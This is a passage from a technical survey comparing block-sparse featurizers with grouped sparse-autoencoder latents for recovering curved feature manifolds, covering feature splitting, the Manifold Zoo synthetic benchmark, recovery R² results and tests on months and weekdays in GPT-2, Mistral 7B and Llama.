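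Engels ended up doubting that dictionary learning was the right tool, because a network may contain far more manifolds than concepts. His example was the embedding, the table that gives each token its initial vector. An SAE with one latent per token can reconstruct the table perfectly with one latent firing at a time, but the tokens probably form many more multi-dimensional shapes than there are tokens. He thought finding these shapes might require studying the network's circuits, the computations that connect its features.

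Success was also hard to measure because researchers knew of only a few circles to check against. Block training might also struggle to beat existing methods such as Matryoshka SAEs and clustering, which had already found those circles. Engels thought a good idea might still exist in this area, but he would not recommend working on it to anyone who had no intuition about where to look.

### Two blocks for one feature

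The block-sparse featurizers of 2026 work much better on synthetic data, but they still split some features between blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram studied this in August 2026, using the Grassmannian featurizer. They built 128 features in a 128-dimensional space, half straight and half curved, and summed four at a time. The featurizer had 256 blocks of three directions each, and four blocks could fire at once. It therefore had two blocks per feature, and each block was large enough to hold any feature.

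Recovery R² is the share of the variance in a feature's true contribution that is reproduced by the block whose firing correlates with the feature most. Over ten random seeds, a single block almost always recovered each straight feature, sphere, helix and torus. The other shapes, including circles, disks and Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral), were recovered by one block on some seeds and split across blocks on others. Features either reached an R² of 0.8 with one or two blocks or did not reach it with eight. Every feature fitted in a single block on at least one seed, so none was impossible to recover. Making some features occur together hardly changed these results.

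Changing the size of the dictionary did not help. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried 128, 256 and 512 blocks, and features split in every case. With 128 blocks there was exactly one per feature, so when one feature split across two blocks, another had no block of its own. Allowing six or eight blocks to fire instead of four caused more splitting, and at eight every feature split. This is unsurprising, because with eight blocks firing for four features, there are two available for each, and the reconstruction loss is no lower for one complete block than for two partial ones. The auxiliary loss that trains inactive blocks made no significant difference, and neither did gradually changing k during training.

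They then followed 83 split pairs through training. They measured overlap as the sum of squared cosines between the two subspaces, which is 0 for perpendicular blocks and 3 for identical three-dimensional ones. Both blocks in a pair began to specialise in the same feature around the third epoch (an epoch is one pass through the data). Their overlap rose to about 0.3, twice the level for random pairs, and then fell until they were almost perpendicular. The two blocks ended up with different axes of the same shape and were never near-copies of each other. This differs from the shattering that Bhalla and colleagues describe in ordinary SAEs, which divides a manifold into separate regions.

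Jerpelea and Ananthram offer a tentative explanation. Early in training, both blocks learn the feature's strongest axes of variation, which brings them closer together. Each block then learns only from the samples on which it fires, which reinforces the differences between them. Once they have separated, each covers variation that the other misses, so gradient descent doesn't eliminate either.

Splitting a circle between two blocks can reduce how much of it they recover. Suppose block A holds u, block B holds v, and only one may fire at a time. A fires wherever |cos θ| is larger than |sin θ|. A alone has a recovery R² of 0.41, and the two blocks alternating reach 0.82, while a single block with both directions would reach 1. The split pair would also reach 1 if both blocks always fired, but the limit of four blocks for four features discourages this. In the experiment, split pairs fired together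 more often than expected by chance, but not very often. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they don't fully understand why training settles on this arrangement.

Dalili and Mahdavi found much less splitting in their synthetic test. With blocks of 16 directions, one block was enough for features of up to 12 dimensions, and 16-dimensional features took 1.2 blocks on average. With blocks of eight, 16-dimensional features took an average of 2.1 blocks, just above the minimum of two. The nuclear-norm penalty was switched off, so it can't explain the result. But they may have missed some splitting, because they counted the blocks needed to span a feature's subspace, regardless of when the blocks fire. That count would not include a redundant extra block.

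Splitting also occurs in real networks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained block-sparse featurizers on the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP and found that most features were spread over several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect on a chosen set of features. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected eight blocks that respond to the names of months. Two of them account for 67% of the total block length on those names, and the dominant one contains the complete ring of months in calendar order. The same selection in an ordinary SAE gave 77 latents, of which the 12 dominant ones account for 28% of the activity. The months were far less fragmented across blocks than across SAE latents, though some of the eight blocks may represent other properties of month names.

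Split blocks end up nearly perpendicular, so looking for overlapping blocks in a finished dictionary won't reveal this kind of splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi compared the 500 most active blocks in one of their GPT-2 models. The largest cosine between the two blocks in a pair had a median of 0.13 and exceeded 0.5 in only 0.16% of pairs (about 200). The low overlap rules out widespread duplication but doesn't show whether blocks have split.

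### Tournament Top-K

Split blocks overlap noticeably for only part of training, so Jerpelea and Ananthram intervene at that stage. Their method, Tournament Top-K, uses a different overlap measure, Ω, which compares only the directions that the blocks actually use. It works as follows:

1. Train with ordinary Top-k selection for about 16 epochs, so that blocks can begin to specialise.
2. From then on, rank the blocks by length for each activation and go down the list.
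3. Accept a block if its overlap with every block already accepted is at most 0.1. Otherwise skip it and record a win for the accepted block that it overlaps.
4. Stop after accepting k blocks.
5. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, make the one with more wins the permanent winner. Whenever the two meet again, keep the winner and exclude the other.

Detecting split features takes more than one threshold. Early in training, pairs that will split a feature look the same as pairs that will settle on different features, and the 0.1 threshold catches true splits only about a third of the time. Decisions at 0.1 are therefore provisional. Pairs don't cross 0.5 in ordinary training, but excluding one of two blocks can push a true split past it.

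Suppose block A lies mostly along u and block B mostly along v, with enough overlap to trigger the rule. When both fire, they reconstruct the circle together, so training puts little pressure on A to learn v. If the rule silences B wherever A is longer, the reconstruction of those points lacks the v component, and training turns A's spare directions towards v. B learns u in the same way. As both blocks approach the full plane, their overlap rises above 0.5, and the rule keeps only one of them. If two blocks represent different features, excluding one doesn't push the other to learn its directions, so they develop separately.

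Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90 on the data with correlated features, which Jerpelea and Ananthram consider their hardest setting. They report results only on synthetic data, where each feature lies in a random subspace and large overlaps between features are rare. In a real network, two distinct features might share some directions, and Tournament Top-K could then stop their blocks from firing on the same activation.

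### Blocks of the wrong size

A block can also hold too many features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three straight features in a single three-dimensional block. The reconstruction loss doesn't penalize this. If the three directions are perpendicular and only one of the features is present, the block reproduces it exactly and leaves the other two coordinates at zero. If two are present, the merged block even uses only one of the k blocks allowed to fire, where separate blocks would use two.

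In a real network, it can be hard to tell whether a block has merged several features. One six-dimensional block that Dalili and Mahdavi trained on GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. The block might represent one broad feature for calendar time or several separate features.

No single block width suited every feature in their experiments. With 30 active coordinates per token, five blocks of width six can fire, or fifteen blocks of width two. Absorption measures how far other units take over when a feature's main units fail to represent it fully. Reducing the width from six to two lowered absorption for the first letters of words from 14.9% to 7.7%, but raised it for concept families such as weekdays and colours from 7.9% to 19.3%. With more active coordinates, the narrow blocks had no consistent advantage on first letters and remained worse on concept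 families.

Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to solve the problem by mixing sizes. They trained 128 blocks of one dimension, 38 of two and 90 of three, hoping that each feature would settle in a block of the right size. They tried four ways of choosing which blocks fire, and all of them failed:

| Selection rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The k longest blocks | Three-dimensional blocks won too often. Most straight features ended up in them, and the curved features collapsed |
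| The k longest after dividing each length by √b | One-dimensional blocks won too often |
| The k longest after subtracting λb from each length, with λ adjustable | Failed in a similar way |
| JumpReLU, which replaces the fixed k with thresholds, plus a penalty on the number of active units | Also failed |

The first two failures probably have a common cause. Other features in the activation add length along every direction of a block, so a three-dimensional block picks up on average about 1.7 (√3) times as much interference as a one-dimensional one. Dividing by √b corrects for that, but it also shrinks the block's response to its own feature. If every feature has length 1, a straight feature in a one-dimensional block still scores 1 after the division, while a helix in a three-dimensional block scores only 0.58.

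A better rule might not be enough, because features attach to blocks in the first few epochs. Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that the mixed dictionary would reach a lower loss than the uniform one if every feature were in the best block for it. But moving a feature between blocks raises the loss for a long time before lowering it, so gradient descent doesn't make the move. Engels ran into much the same obstacle when he shuffled his latents. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that something like Tournament Top-K may be needed here too.

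Blocks can also merge features in a different way in crosscoders, which use one code to reconstruct the activations of two models. In an ordinary crosscoder, each latent is a single number, so both models' decoders have to use it at the same strength. A block has several coordinates, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found that one model's decoder could use some coordinates while the other model's decoder used the rest. A feature found only in the first model then shared a block with an unrelated feature found only in the second. Reserving some blocks for each model made this much rarer.

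### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The designs differ in several ways that might explain why the later ones worked better:

| Design | Negative coordinates | How blocks are selected | Directions inside a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group SAE, 2024 | No | Penalty on block length | Made perpendicular by an extra penalty |
| Vanilla featurizer | Yes | The k longest | Free to overlap |
| Grassmannian featurizer | Yes | The k longest | Perpendicular by construction |
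| Group lasso featurizer | Yes | Learned thresholds and a penalty on block length | Free to overlap |
| SASA (Dalili and Mahdavi) | Yes | The s longest | Free to overlap |

Perpendicular directions don't seem to be the main reason. The 2024 team got perpendicular directions by adding the extra penalty, but several blocks still shared each circle. Fel and colleagues built three featurizers, and all three recovered synthetic manifolds with an average R² of at least 0.93, even though only the Grassmannian one requires perpendicular directions.

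Selecting a fixed number of blocks doesn't explain the improvement either. The group lasso featurizer doesn't fix the number and does about as well as the other two, while the 2024 Top-k version did badly. However, Engels gives few details of that version and doesn't say whether it selected whole blocks or individual latents.

Negative coordinates are the most likely explanation, though this is an inference. All the 2026 designs in the table allow them, and without them a block of two can't cover a circle. Fel and colleagues also say that a code with negative coordinates can recover some sums of features that a code limited by a ReLU can't. They raised SMixAE's recovery R² from 0.71 to 0.85 by removing its leaky ReLU and changing its selection rule, but they made both changes together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the leaky ReLU.

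The synthetic tests also differed in difficulty. The 2024 test put 1,600 circles, whose dimensions add up to 3,200, in a 200-dimensional space, with about 16 circles present at a time. Fel and colleagues put 128 features, whose dimensions add up to roughly 240, in a 128-dimensional space, with four present at a time. Even ordinary SAEs recovered only about half of the variance in the 2024 data, so some of the later success may come from easier data. None of these studies tested a 2026 featurizer on the 1,600 circles.

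## Tests on synthetic data with known shapes

Nobody has a full list of the features in a real network, so researchers can't check a promising cluster or block against the true features. With synthetic data, they can make this check by adding up points from known shapes, training a dictionary on the sums alone, and comparing the results with the original shapes.

### The shared test bed

Most of the scores come from a dataset designed by Fel and colleagues, which Jerpelea and Ananthram call the Manifold Zoo. It has 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half are straight segments, and the rest need two or three dimensions each:

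| Shape | Number | Intrinsic dimension | Spanning dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Disk | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Sphere | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Torus | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Möbius strip | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Swiss roll | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Helix | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Fel and colleagues centre each shape on zero and rescale it so that all features have the same average size. Otherwise the Swiss rolls, whose raw coordinates are large, would dominate the loss. They place each shape in a random subspace. Each sample is the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen features, with no added noise. They use 300,000 samples for training and 100,000 for testing. The shapes' spanning dimensions add up to 237, so the subspaces have to overlap, but the four features in a sample need only seven or eight dimensions on average.

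The score is recovery R², computed for the block whose firing best predicts when the feature is present:

R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

Here m is the feature's true contribution to a sample, m̂ is the block's contribution, and m̄ is the average of m. Both sums run over the samples that contain the feature. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score of 0 means the block does no better than always predicting m̄. The overall score is the average over features.

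Recovery R² is computed only on samples that contain the feature, so a block that holds two features can still score highly. Suppose a block reproduces features A and B exactly. Its contribution is wrong for A only when B is also present, which happens in 2.4% of A's samples if features are independent. Recovery R² for A is then still about 0.98. It would fall to 0.5 if B were present in half of A's samples.

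### Blocks and other designs

Fel and colleagues reported each method at its best settings:

| Method | Mean recovery R² |
|---|---|
| Oracle that knows the true subspaces of the active features | 0.99 |
| The three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers, with its subspaces added together | 0.88 |
| SMixAE, repaired | 0.85 |
| SMixAE, as published | 0.71 |
| Top-k SAE | 0.53 |
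| Mixture of factor analyzers, as published | 0.38 |

The published mixture, which can choose between regions but not add them, did worst. Its R² for reconstructing whole samples levelled off at about 0.47, so it missed much of the data regardless of how well it separated the features.

The SAE's score needs careful interpretation because it doesn't come from grouping. For each feature, Fel and colleagues used the true contribution to pick the best-fitting latents, taking as many as the feature's spanning dimension. The SAE was the vanilla featurizer with a block size of 1, so its latents could be negative, and two of them could in principle represent a circle.

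In their post about the method, Fel and colleagues describe this choice of latents as an advantage for the SAE. It does help the SAE relative to a grouping method that must find the latents without knowing the answer. But it also limits how many latents can be used, while a cluster can include any number. If 32 latents tile a circle and fire one at a time, the best two reproduce about a sixteenth of it, and all 32 reproduce nearly everything. The score of 0.53 therefore measures how compactly the SAE stores features, and a good grouping method could score higher with the same SAE.

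### Blocks against grouped latents

Jerpelea and Ananthram directly compared the two approaches. They tested the Grassmannian featurizer from their study of splitting, which has 256 blocks of three directions, against an SAE with the same number of parameters and 12 active latents per sample. They evaluated the SAE with and without grouping its latents. They used two versions of the dataset, one with independent features and one in which some features tended to occur together.

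| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE with ValuePCA grouping | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE with partial-correlation grouping | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The score for single latents is low mainly because a latent has only one direction. If latents are non-negative, as in an ordinary SAE, one latent can reproduce at most half of a segment centred on zero, or a quarter of a circle. This limit averages somewhere between 0.35 and 0.4 over all the shapes, so the SAE's latents were probably about as good as single latents could be. Grouping the latents recovered much of what single latents missed, at least when features were independent.

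Jerpelea and Ananthram say only that ValuePCA groups latents by their firing statistics. The name suggests a principal component analysis of the firing strengths, which puts latents that rise and fall together on the same component.

Partial correlation measures the link between two latents after removing what the other latents can predict about each of them. If Ω is the inverse of the latents' covariance matrix, the partial correlation between latents i and j is

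−Ωᵢⱼ / √(ΩᵢᵢΩⱼⱼ)

An example shows why correlated features cause trouble and why partial correlation copes better. Take two circles, each present in one sample in 32, and suppose that whenever one is present, the other is present half the time. An SAE stores each circle exactly, with latents u, −u, v and −v. The correlations between the latents' firing strengths are:

| Pair of latents | Correlation | Partial correlation |
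|---|---|---|
| u and v on the same circle | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| u and −u on the same circle | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| One latent from each circle | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Ordinary correlation links u more strongly to every latent on the other circle than to −u, the opposite latent on its own circle. A method that relies on this correlation is likely to merge the two circles or leave out −u. Partial correlation largely avoids this mistake because the other latents on u's circle already indicate that the circle is present, so a latent on the other circle adds little information about u. Partial correlation also gives opposite latents a clear negative link, which is useful if the grouping method uses the size of a link and not just its sign.

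A merged cluster would score only 0.5 on each of these circles, even if it reproduced both perfectly. If the circles were independent, the same cluster would score about 0.97. Part of the drop from 0.60 to 0.41 may therefore come from clusters that had already merged features in the independent data, where merging barely lowered the score. Jerpelea and Ananthram attribute the drop to features firing together, which causes the methods to merge them by mistake. Both effects probably contribute, but the averages don't show how much each one does.

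Blocks kept their score because neither their training nor their scoring depends on sorting units by co-occurrence. Their lead over the better grouping method grew from 0.12 to 0.18. The result supports blocks most strongly for features that share contexts, such as weekdays and months, though Jerpelea and Ananthram don't report how strong the correlations were.

### Ten training runs

A method could score well on average but find different features each time it is trained. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten runs with different seeds. Segments, spheres, helices and tori were almost always recovered whole, while the other shapes were split on some seeds.

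They also correlated the firing of every block in one run with the firing of every block in another. Most blocks in the first run had one clear match in the second, but the match was weaker for blocks whose features tended to split. Training therefore finds mostly the same units each time, and the instability is concentrated in particular shapes.

The splits also account for much of the gap between 0.77 and a perfect score. On the correlated data, ordinary Top-k selection recovered 77% of manifolds well. If that percentage is out of all the features, and the well-recovered ones average about 0.9, the rest must average about 0.33. The score of 0.77 would then combine features that one block reproduces well with features that one block reproduces only partly.

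### Why the block scores differ

Fel and colleagues reported at least 0.93 for all three of their featurizers, compared with 0.77 in the direct contest. A third set of scores helps to explain the difference. In November 2026, *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* included a rebuilt version of the dataset and trained the published featurizers on it, using 256 blocks of four directions, 200 epochs and three seeds. The matching of features to blocks used separate samples from the final test. The results were:

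| Featurizer | Mean recovery R² | Range over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.968 | 0.962 to 0.973 |
| Group lasso | 0.933 | 0.917 to 0.948 |
| Grassmannian | 0.868 | 0.861 to 0.877 |

The type of featurizer thus makes a difference of 0.10 with everything else nearly equal, and Jerpelea and Ananthram tested only the Grassmannian one. The Grassmannian featurizer has no separate encoder weights, so its blocks also pick up the parts of other features that lie along the blocks' directions. With three other features present, this interference is on average 3b/128 of a feature's variance, where b is the block size. Recovery is therefore limited to about 0.93 for blocks of three and 0.91 for blocks of four, even if every block has found exactly the right subspace. The vanilla featurizer can learn to cancel part of this interference.

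The rest of the gap probably comes from block size and training. The Grassmannian featurizer in the contest had blocks of three, so a three-dimensional feature takes up every direction in its block. Fel and colleagues searched over block size, number of blocks and number of active blocks, and trained for a few hundred epochs. The rebuilt test covered two learning rates and used the checkpoint with the lowest reconstruction error. Jerpelea and Ananthram used fixed settings for the contest and don't say how long they trained. The number of blocks can't be the cause, since the best vanilla featurizer that Fel and colleagues found also had 256.

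If a split feature scores about 0.4, the vanilla version's average of 0.968 means that at most a few percent of features were split. The frequent splits in the contest may therefore be a weakness of the Grassmannian featurizer at those settings more than of blocks in general. Nobody has repeated the ten-seed experiment with the vanilla version.

*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* also reports a supervised version, trained with labels for which features were present and the true contribution of each one. It scored 0.982, and all 128 features were above 0.90 in every run. Its dictionary had the same size and form as the vanilla one, so blocks of four can hold every feature in this dataset at once. The vanilla dictionary, trained without labels, came within 0.015 of that score. The rebuilt test didn't include post hoc grouping, so it adds no evidence about whether block training or grouping afterwards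 works better.

### Grouping at different sparsity limits

Grouping depends heavily on how many SAE latents can be active at once. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on an earlier version of the dataset, with 48 features made from six variants of each of the eight shapes. Each sample again contained four features in a 128-dimensional space. The dimensions spanned by the features add up to only 126, so this mixture is less crowded than the later one. They trained Top-k SAEs with 512 latents on 2 million samples, with 3 to 25 latents active.

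They measured capture by selecting latents greedily, as they did on Llama. When they selected as many latents as the feature's spanning dimension, the score was highest with about four active latents and lower with fewer or more.

That peak is surprising, because four active latents allow only one per feature, and most of the shapes need at least two directions. Some of the apparent decline at higher limits may come from the measure, which gives exact codes a low score if they use two latents per dimension. Top-k selection keeps the largest values, which are almost always positive, so an SAE with a higher limit might store a circle exactly as u, −u, v and −v. The best two of those latents reproduce only half of the circle's variance. Bhalla and colleagues also tried up to two extra latents per feature, which is enough for the four latents of a circle but not for the six of a sphere.

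They then fitted an Ising model to the SAE's firing patterns, without using the true features. The couplings formed clean groups that matched the manifolds when about 8 to 16 latents were active. With fewer, features shared latents and the groups were faint, and with more, each manifold's latents split into several smaller groups. Grouping therefore worked best with two to four times as many active latents as capture did, so an SAE can fail the test for capture and still be suitable for grouping.

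Bhalla and colleagues decoded the groups separately and recovered recognisable versions of all eight shapes. They show this in plots and don't give a recovery R² for the groups, so the result can't go in the same table as the blocks' results.

The direct comparison also omits Ising couplings, the most carefully argued way to group latents. Partial correlation is the closest substitute, but Bhalla and colleagues point out that it detects direct links exactly only when the variables are Gaussian. SAE codes are not Gaussian, because most of their entries are zero. The difference between Ising couplings and partial correlation matters most for shattered manifolds, whose latents exclude each other but can have partial correlations close to zero. Ising grouping might therefore have scored higher than 0.59 on correlated features.

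There are reasons to doubt that the Ising model would have closed the gap. The SAE in the comparison had 12 active latents, which is within the range where the Ising groups were clean, so several latents probably fired together on each curved feature. Using partial correlation is less of a disadvantage in that case. Jerpelea and Ananthram also report trying Ising-style couplings on SAEs for vision models "without great success", but they give no details. Running the Ising model on their synthetic SAE would settle the question, and it would take little compute because the dictionary is so small.

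### Larger features and tight budgets

The Manifold Zoo stops at three dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi went up to 16, again with four features per sample, in the test where a tight limit made a Top-k SAE spread the largest features over hundreds of latents. They also measured how much of the variance inside each feature's subspace the SAE and SASA, their block-based method, reconstructed:

| Dictionary | 1 dimension | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 12 dimensions | 16 dimensions |
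|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, 64 active latents | 99.5% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.6% | 92.6% |
| SASA, four active blocks of 16 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| Top-k, 32 active latents | 99.6% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 47.1% |
| SASA, four active blocks of 8 | 91.6% | 96.0% | 97.6% | 84.1% | 83.0% |

With 64 active coordinates, SASA did better on everything except one-dimensional features. With 32, it did much better on the largest features but worse on those of 1, 4 and 12 dimensions. This is probably because a feature of 12 or 16 dimensions needs two blocks of eight, but only four blocks can fire for the four features in a sample, so one large feature can leave too few for the others. An SAE can divide the same 32 coordinates more flexibly.

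These percentages measure how well the whole dictionary reconstructs the data, not whether one block or cluster isolates a feature, and Dalili and Mahdavi didn't group the SAE's latents. The test does show that blocks lose some of their advantage when their size is wrong for the data. Tests on the Manifold Zoo can't show this, because they use blocks of three or four and no feature has more than three dimensions.

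### Data that fits the blocks' assumptions

The synthetic data follows the model from which Fel and colleagues derived block sparsity. The featurizer's settings also roughly match the size of the subspaces and the expected number of features. Jerpelea and Ananthram set the number of active blocks to four to match the data, and they say blocks should succeed in this setup. When they raised the number to eight, every feature split. In a real network, nobody knows the right number, and it probably varies from token to token.

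Post hoc grouping also relies on features adding up, but it has to infer the size of each cluster from the data. The comparison is a fair test of whether blocks can do what their designers intended, but it is weaker evidence about which method would do better on activations that break the blocks' assumptions. For instance, all the features here are equally common and equally large, whereas a language model's features probably differ widely in both frequency and size.

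One test of grouping uses a trained network instead of data built to this formula. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a small transformer on sequences generated by five independent hidden processes. The processes shared a vocabulary of 432 tokens, so each token carried information about all five. Predicting the next token requires tracking the probability of each hidden state. The possible values of these probabilities form a simplex, which is a triangle for three states and a tetrahedron for four. The true shapes are known, but the network learns its own way of representing them.

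Levinson grouped the SAE's latents by decoder direction using k-subspace clustering. This method looks for sets of directions that lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace, so it can join latents that are perpendicular to each other. It found all five components without labels and identified the right number of corners for each. The mean R² on new data was 0.61, but this measures how well a regression on the cluster predicts the true probabilities, so it isn't comparable with recovery R². The result is some evidence that decoder directions can be useful for grouping. Earlier tests of direction relied instead on the cosine between individual pairs. Levinson didn't train blocks on the same network.

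Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that most synthetic tests are too small and unrealistic for meaningful comparisons between SAE designs. Their alternative is a large standard dataset in which features are correlated, form hierarchies and share dimensions. But every feature in it is a single direction, because it is meant to test whether SAEs work when the linear representation hypothesis is true. The dataset would need curved features before it could be used to compare blocks with grouped latents.

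## Tests on known geometry in real networks

Researchers can't see a feature's true contribution to an activation in a trained network, so they test clusters and blocks with inputs whose values they control. They can write a sentence about a Tuesday or draw a curve at an angle of 40 degrees, then check whether a cluster or block places that input correctly relative to others. Without the true contributions, the scores are less exact than in synthetic tests, but the activations are real and may not fit the assumptions of either method.

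### Which shapes count as known

| Concept | Network | Reported shape | What sets the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Circle | The day named in the text |
| Month | GPT-2, Mistral 7B | Circle | The month named in the text |
| Year | GPT-2 (20th century only) | Circle | The year named in the text |
| Year | Llama 3.1 8B | Helix | The year named in the text |
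| Colour | Llama 3.1 8B | Paraboloid | A hex code, the six-character code for a colour on a screen |
| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Line | The number of degrees |
| Political bias | Llama 3.1 8B | A single continuous scale | A label attached to each text |
| Curve orientation | InceptionV1 | Closed curve | The angle at which the experimenter draws the curve |

The experimenter knows the value of each input, but the shape is less certain because researchers inferred it from plots of the network's activations. For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues inserted each of 150 temperatures into the same sentence about the weather, and each of about 900 hex codes into the same sentence about colours, then plotted the main principal components. Similar values lay close together. The colours formed a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it in a circle and lightness as the other dimension.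 Political bias is the least certain case because GPT-5 generated the data by varying an existing synthetic dataset, so the "true" values are labels rather than measurements.

The shape reported for years can depend on the viewing angle. A helix seen along its axis looks like a circle, so the circle that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 and the helix in Llama may be similar arrangements. Any plot of two or three components also leaves a lot out. In GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi needed 14 principal components to explain 90% of the variance among prompts containing words for times, and 33 for prompts about places.

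Interventions provide a second kind of evidence. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations in small steps from the average for one value to the average for the next, and the probabilities of related words changed smoothly. Dalili and Mahdavi moved activations around the rings in Mistral 7B and changed which day or month the model predicted. So these directions affect the output. The interventions are weaker evidence about the curve between the known points, because a network's output changes continuously along any path between two activations. Gupta and colleagues found that a point halfway between two days had almost no effect on the hour Llama predicted.

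InceptionV1 is the cleanest case. An experimenter can draw a curve at any angle, so the underlying quantity is undoubtedly continuous.

### Clusters in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues ran their Ising method, without labels, on one of the SAEs they had trained on Llama. It found separate clusters of latents for temperature, colours and political bias, each with a coherent shape. Another cluster was the previously unknown manifold for scientific uncertainty, where a text's position reflected how much measurement error or imprecision it described.

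They judged success by visual inspection. For the known concepts, they could compare the clusters with the manifolds they had already found using labelled sentences. They give no recovery score for any cluster and don't say how much of a concept's variation its cluster reproduces.

Two of the three known concepts, temperature and political bias, are also fairly easy tests because each runs along a single scale. If a cluster contained just one latent for cold and one for heat, and each fired more strongly towards its own end, a plot of the cluster would already put the temperatures in order. Colour is harder, since a cluster has to preserve a closed loop of hues. The researchers don't name clusters for weekdays or years, where the same SAEs showed clear tiling, though such clusters may have been present.

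Bhalla and colleagues also don't report how many clusters someone would have to inspect to find these four, so it is unclear whether firing statistics gave a better yield than the five circles Engels and colleagues found among about 2,500 clusters.

The uncertainty manifold is the most interesting of the four results because the researchers weren't looking for it and hadn't designed the method to find it. It also has the least support, since no earlier labels exist to check it against. The researchers present the method as a way to generate hypotheses, which seems right. A natural next step would be to write sentences that report the same measurement with errors from 0.1% to 50% and test whether the cluster orders them by size of error.

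### Months in Mistral 7B

The clearest language-model result for blocks comes from Dalili and Mahdavi, who used SASA to find the months arranged in a ring. Two blocks supplied 67% of the selected units' activity, compared with 28% for the 12 dominant SAE latents.

The two dictionaries differ in more than their design. The SAE is the one that Engels and colleagues trained:

| | Ordinary SAE | SASA |
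|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Numbers active per token | 285 | 80 |
| Units selected for months | 77 latents | 8 blocks |
| Directions in those units | 77 | 64 |
| Directions in the dominant units | 12 | 16 |

With 285 latents firing on each token, more of them will tend to respond to any given word, so some of the spread across 77 latents may come from this setting. The last two rows show that SASA used about as many directions for the months as the SAE did, but grouped them into a tenth as many units for a person to find and interpret. SASA's dominant blocks also carried a much larger share of the activity than a similar number of SAE directions, so its representation of the months was more concentrated.

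The ring appears in a plot of twelve averages, one per month, within the dominant block. Averaging removes the scatter among individual tokens, so the plot doesn't show how reliably a single occurrence of "March" falls between February and April.

Engels and colleagues had already found a ring of months in this SAE by grouping its latents. The figure of 77 latents describes the SAE before grouping. A fair comparison with the 67% would use the share of month activity that falls within their cluster, but neither team reports it.

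### Predicting the member of a family

A unit that represents a whole feature, such as the weekday, should indicate both that a weekday is present and which one it is. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this in GPT-2 on ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals.

This time they trained the SAEs themselves and matched the budgets. Every dictionary had 24,576 decoder directions, 300 million training tokens and about 120 active numbers per token, which for SASA meant 20 blocks of six. The test then worked as follows:

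1. Collect occurrences of each family's members from ordinary text.
2. Rank the units by how well their firing separates the family from 20,000 other tokens. Discard any unit that fires on less than half of the family's examples.
3. Keep the best block, or up to six of the best latents, so that each method has at most six directions.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict the member from the selected numbers, and measure its accuracy on new examples.

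SASA reached 86.2%, while the best ordinary SAE, a BatchTopK model, reached 68.9%. With four blocks for SASA and 24 latents for the SAE, the scores rose to 94.8% and 86.7%, which roughly halved the gap.

The second step puts a tiled representation at a disadvantage. When a family has several equally common members, a latent that fires on only one of them fires on too few examples to pass the test. For example, a latent that fires only on Tuesdays fires on about a seventh of the day-of-the-week examples. Such latents are common in ordinary SAEs and are the most useful for telling the days apart. The surviving latents respond to days of the week in general and may carry little information about which day it is.

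This filter seems to have affected the results. In smaller dictionaries with 30 active numbers per token, raising the limit from six latents to 24 did not change the accuracy of any of the three types of SAE, which ranged from 48.5% to 52.7%, probably because no further latents passed the filter. SASA scored 69.2% at that setting, so its advantage there is better evidence of how the SAE divides information among its latents than of what information it contains.

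A cluster made by post hoc grouping wouldn't face this restriction. It could include a separate latent for each day, and those seven latents would identify the day almost perfectly. The experiment compares blocks with small sets of individually selected latents, so it doesn't measure how well grouping could do.

High accuracy on this test doesn't require a circle either, because a classifier can tell the seven days apart wherever they lie, provided that flat boundaries separate them. A block that put the days in a random order could score as well as one that put them in calendar order. The result supports the claim that one block can represent both presence and position, but only the plots give evidence about the shape.

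### Feature absorption

Suppose an SAE has one latent for days of the week in general and another for Sunday. If the Sunday latent's direction already includes the component that all days of the week share, the general latent can stay inactive on Sunday, which leaves one fewer active latent without making the reconstruction worse. This is an example of feature absorption, and it would lead someone reading the general latent to conclude that Sunday isn't a day of the week.

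Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption with an existing benchmark based on the first letters of words. For each letter, a linear probe trained on GPT-2's activations gives a direction that indicates whether a word starts with that letter. The letter's main latents are the few that detect it best. Suppose a word's activation has a component of 10 along the probe direction. If the main latents contribute 4 and another latent contributes 6, that other latent has absorbed 60% of the feature. Mean absorption is the average of this share over words. Full absorption counts only the cases in which all the main latents are inactive and another latent contributes a substantial part of the component.

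They then extended the method to the same ten families of concepts. The table gives mean absorption in the matched dictionaries, with the best of three ordinary SAE types in each case:

| Active numbers per token | First letters, SASA | First letters, best SAE | Concept families, SASA | Concept families, best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7% | 9.1% | 5.5% | 32.0% |
| 120 | 11.3% | 21.7% | 23.9% | 46.4% |
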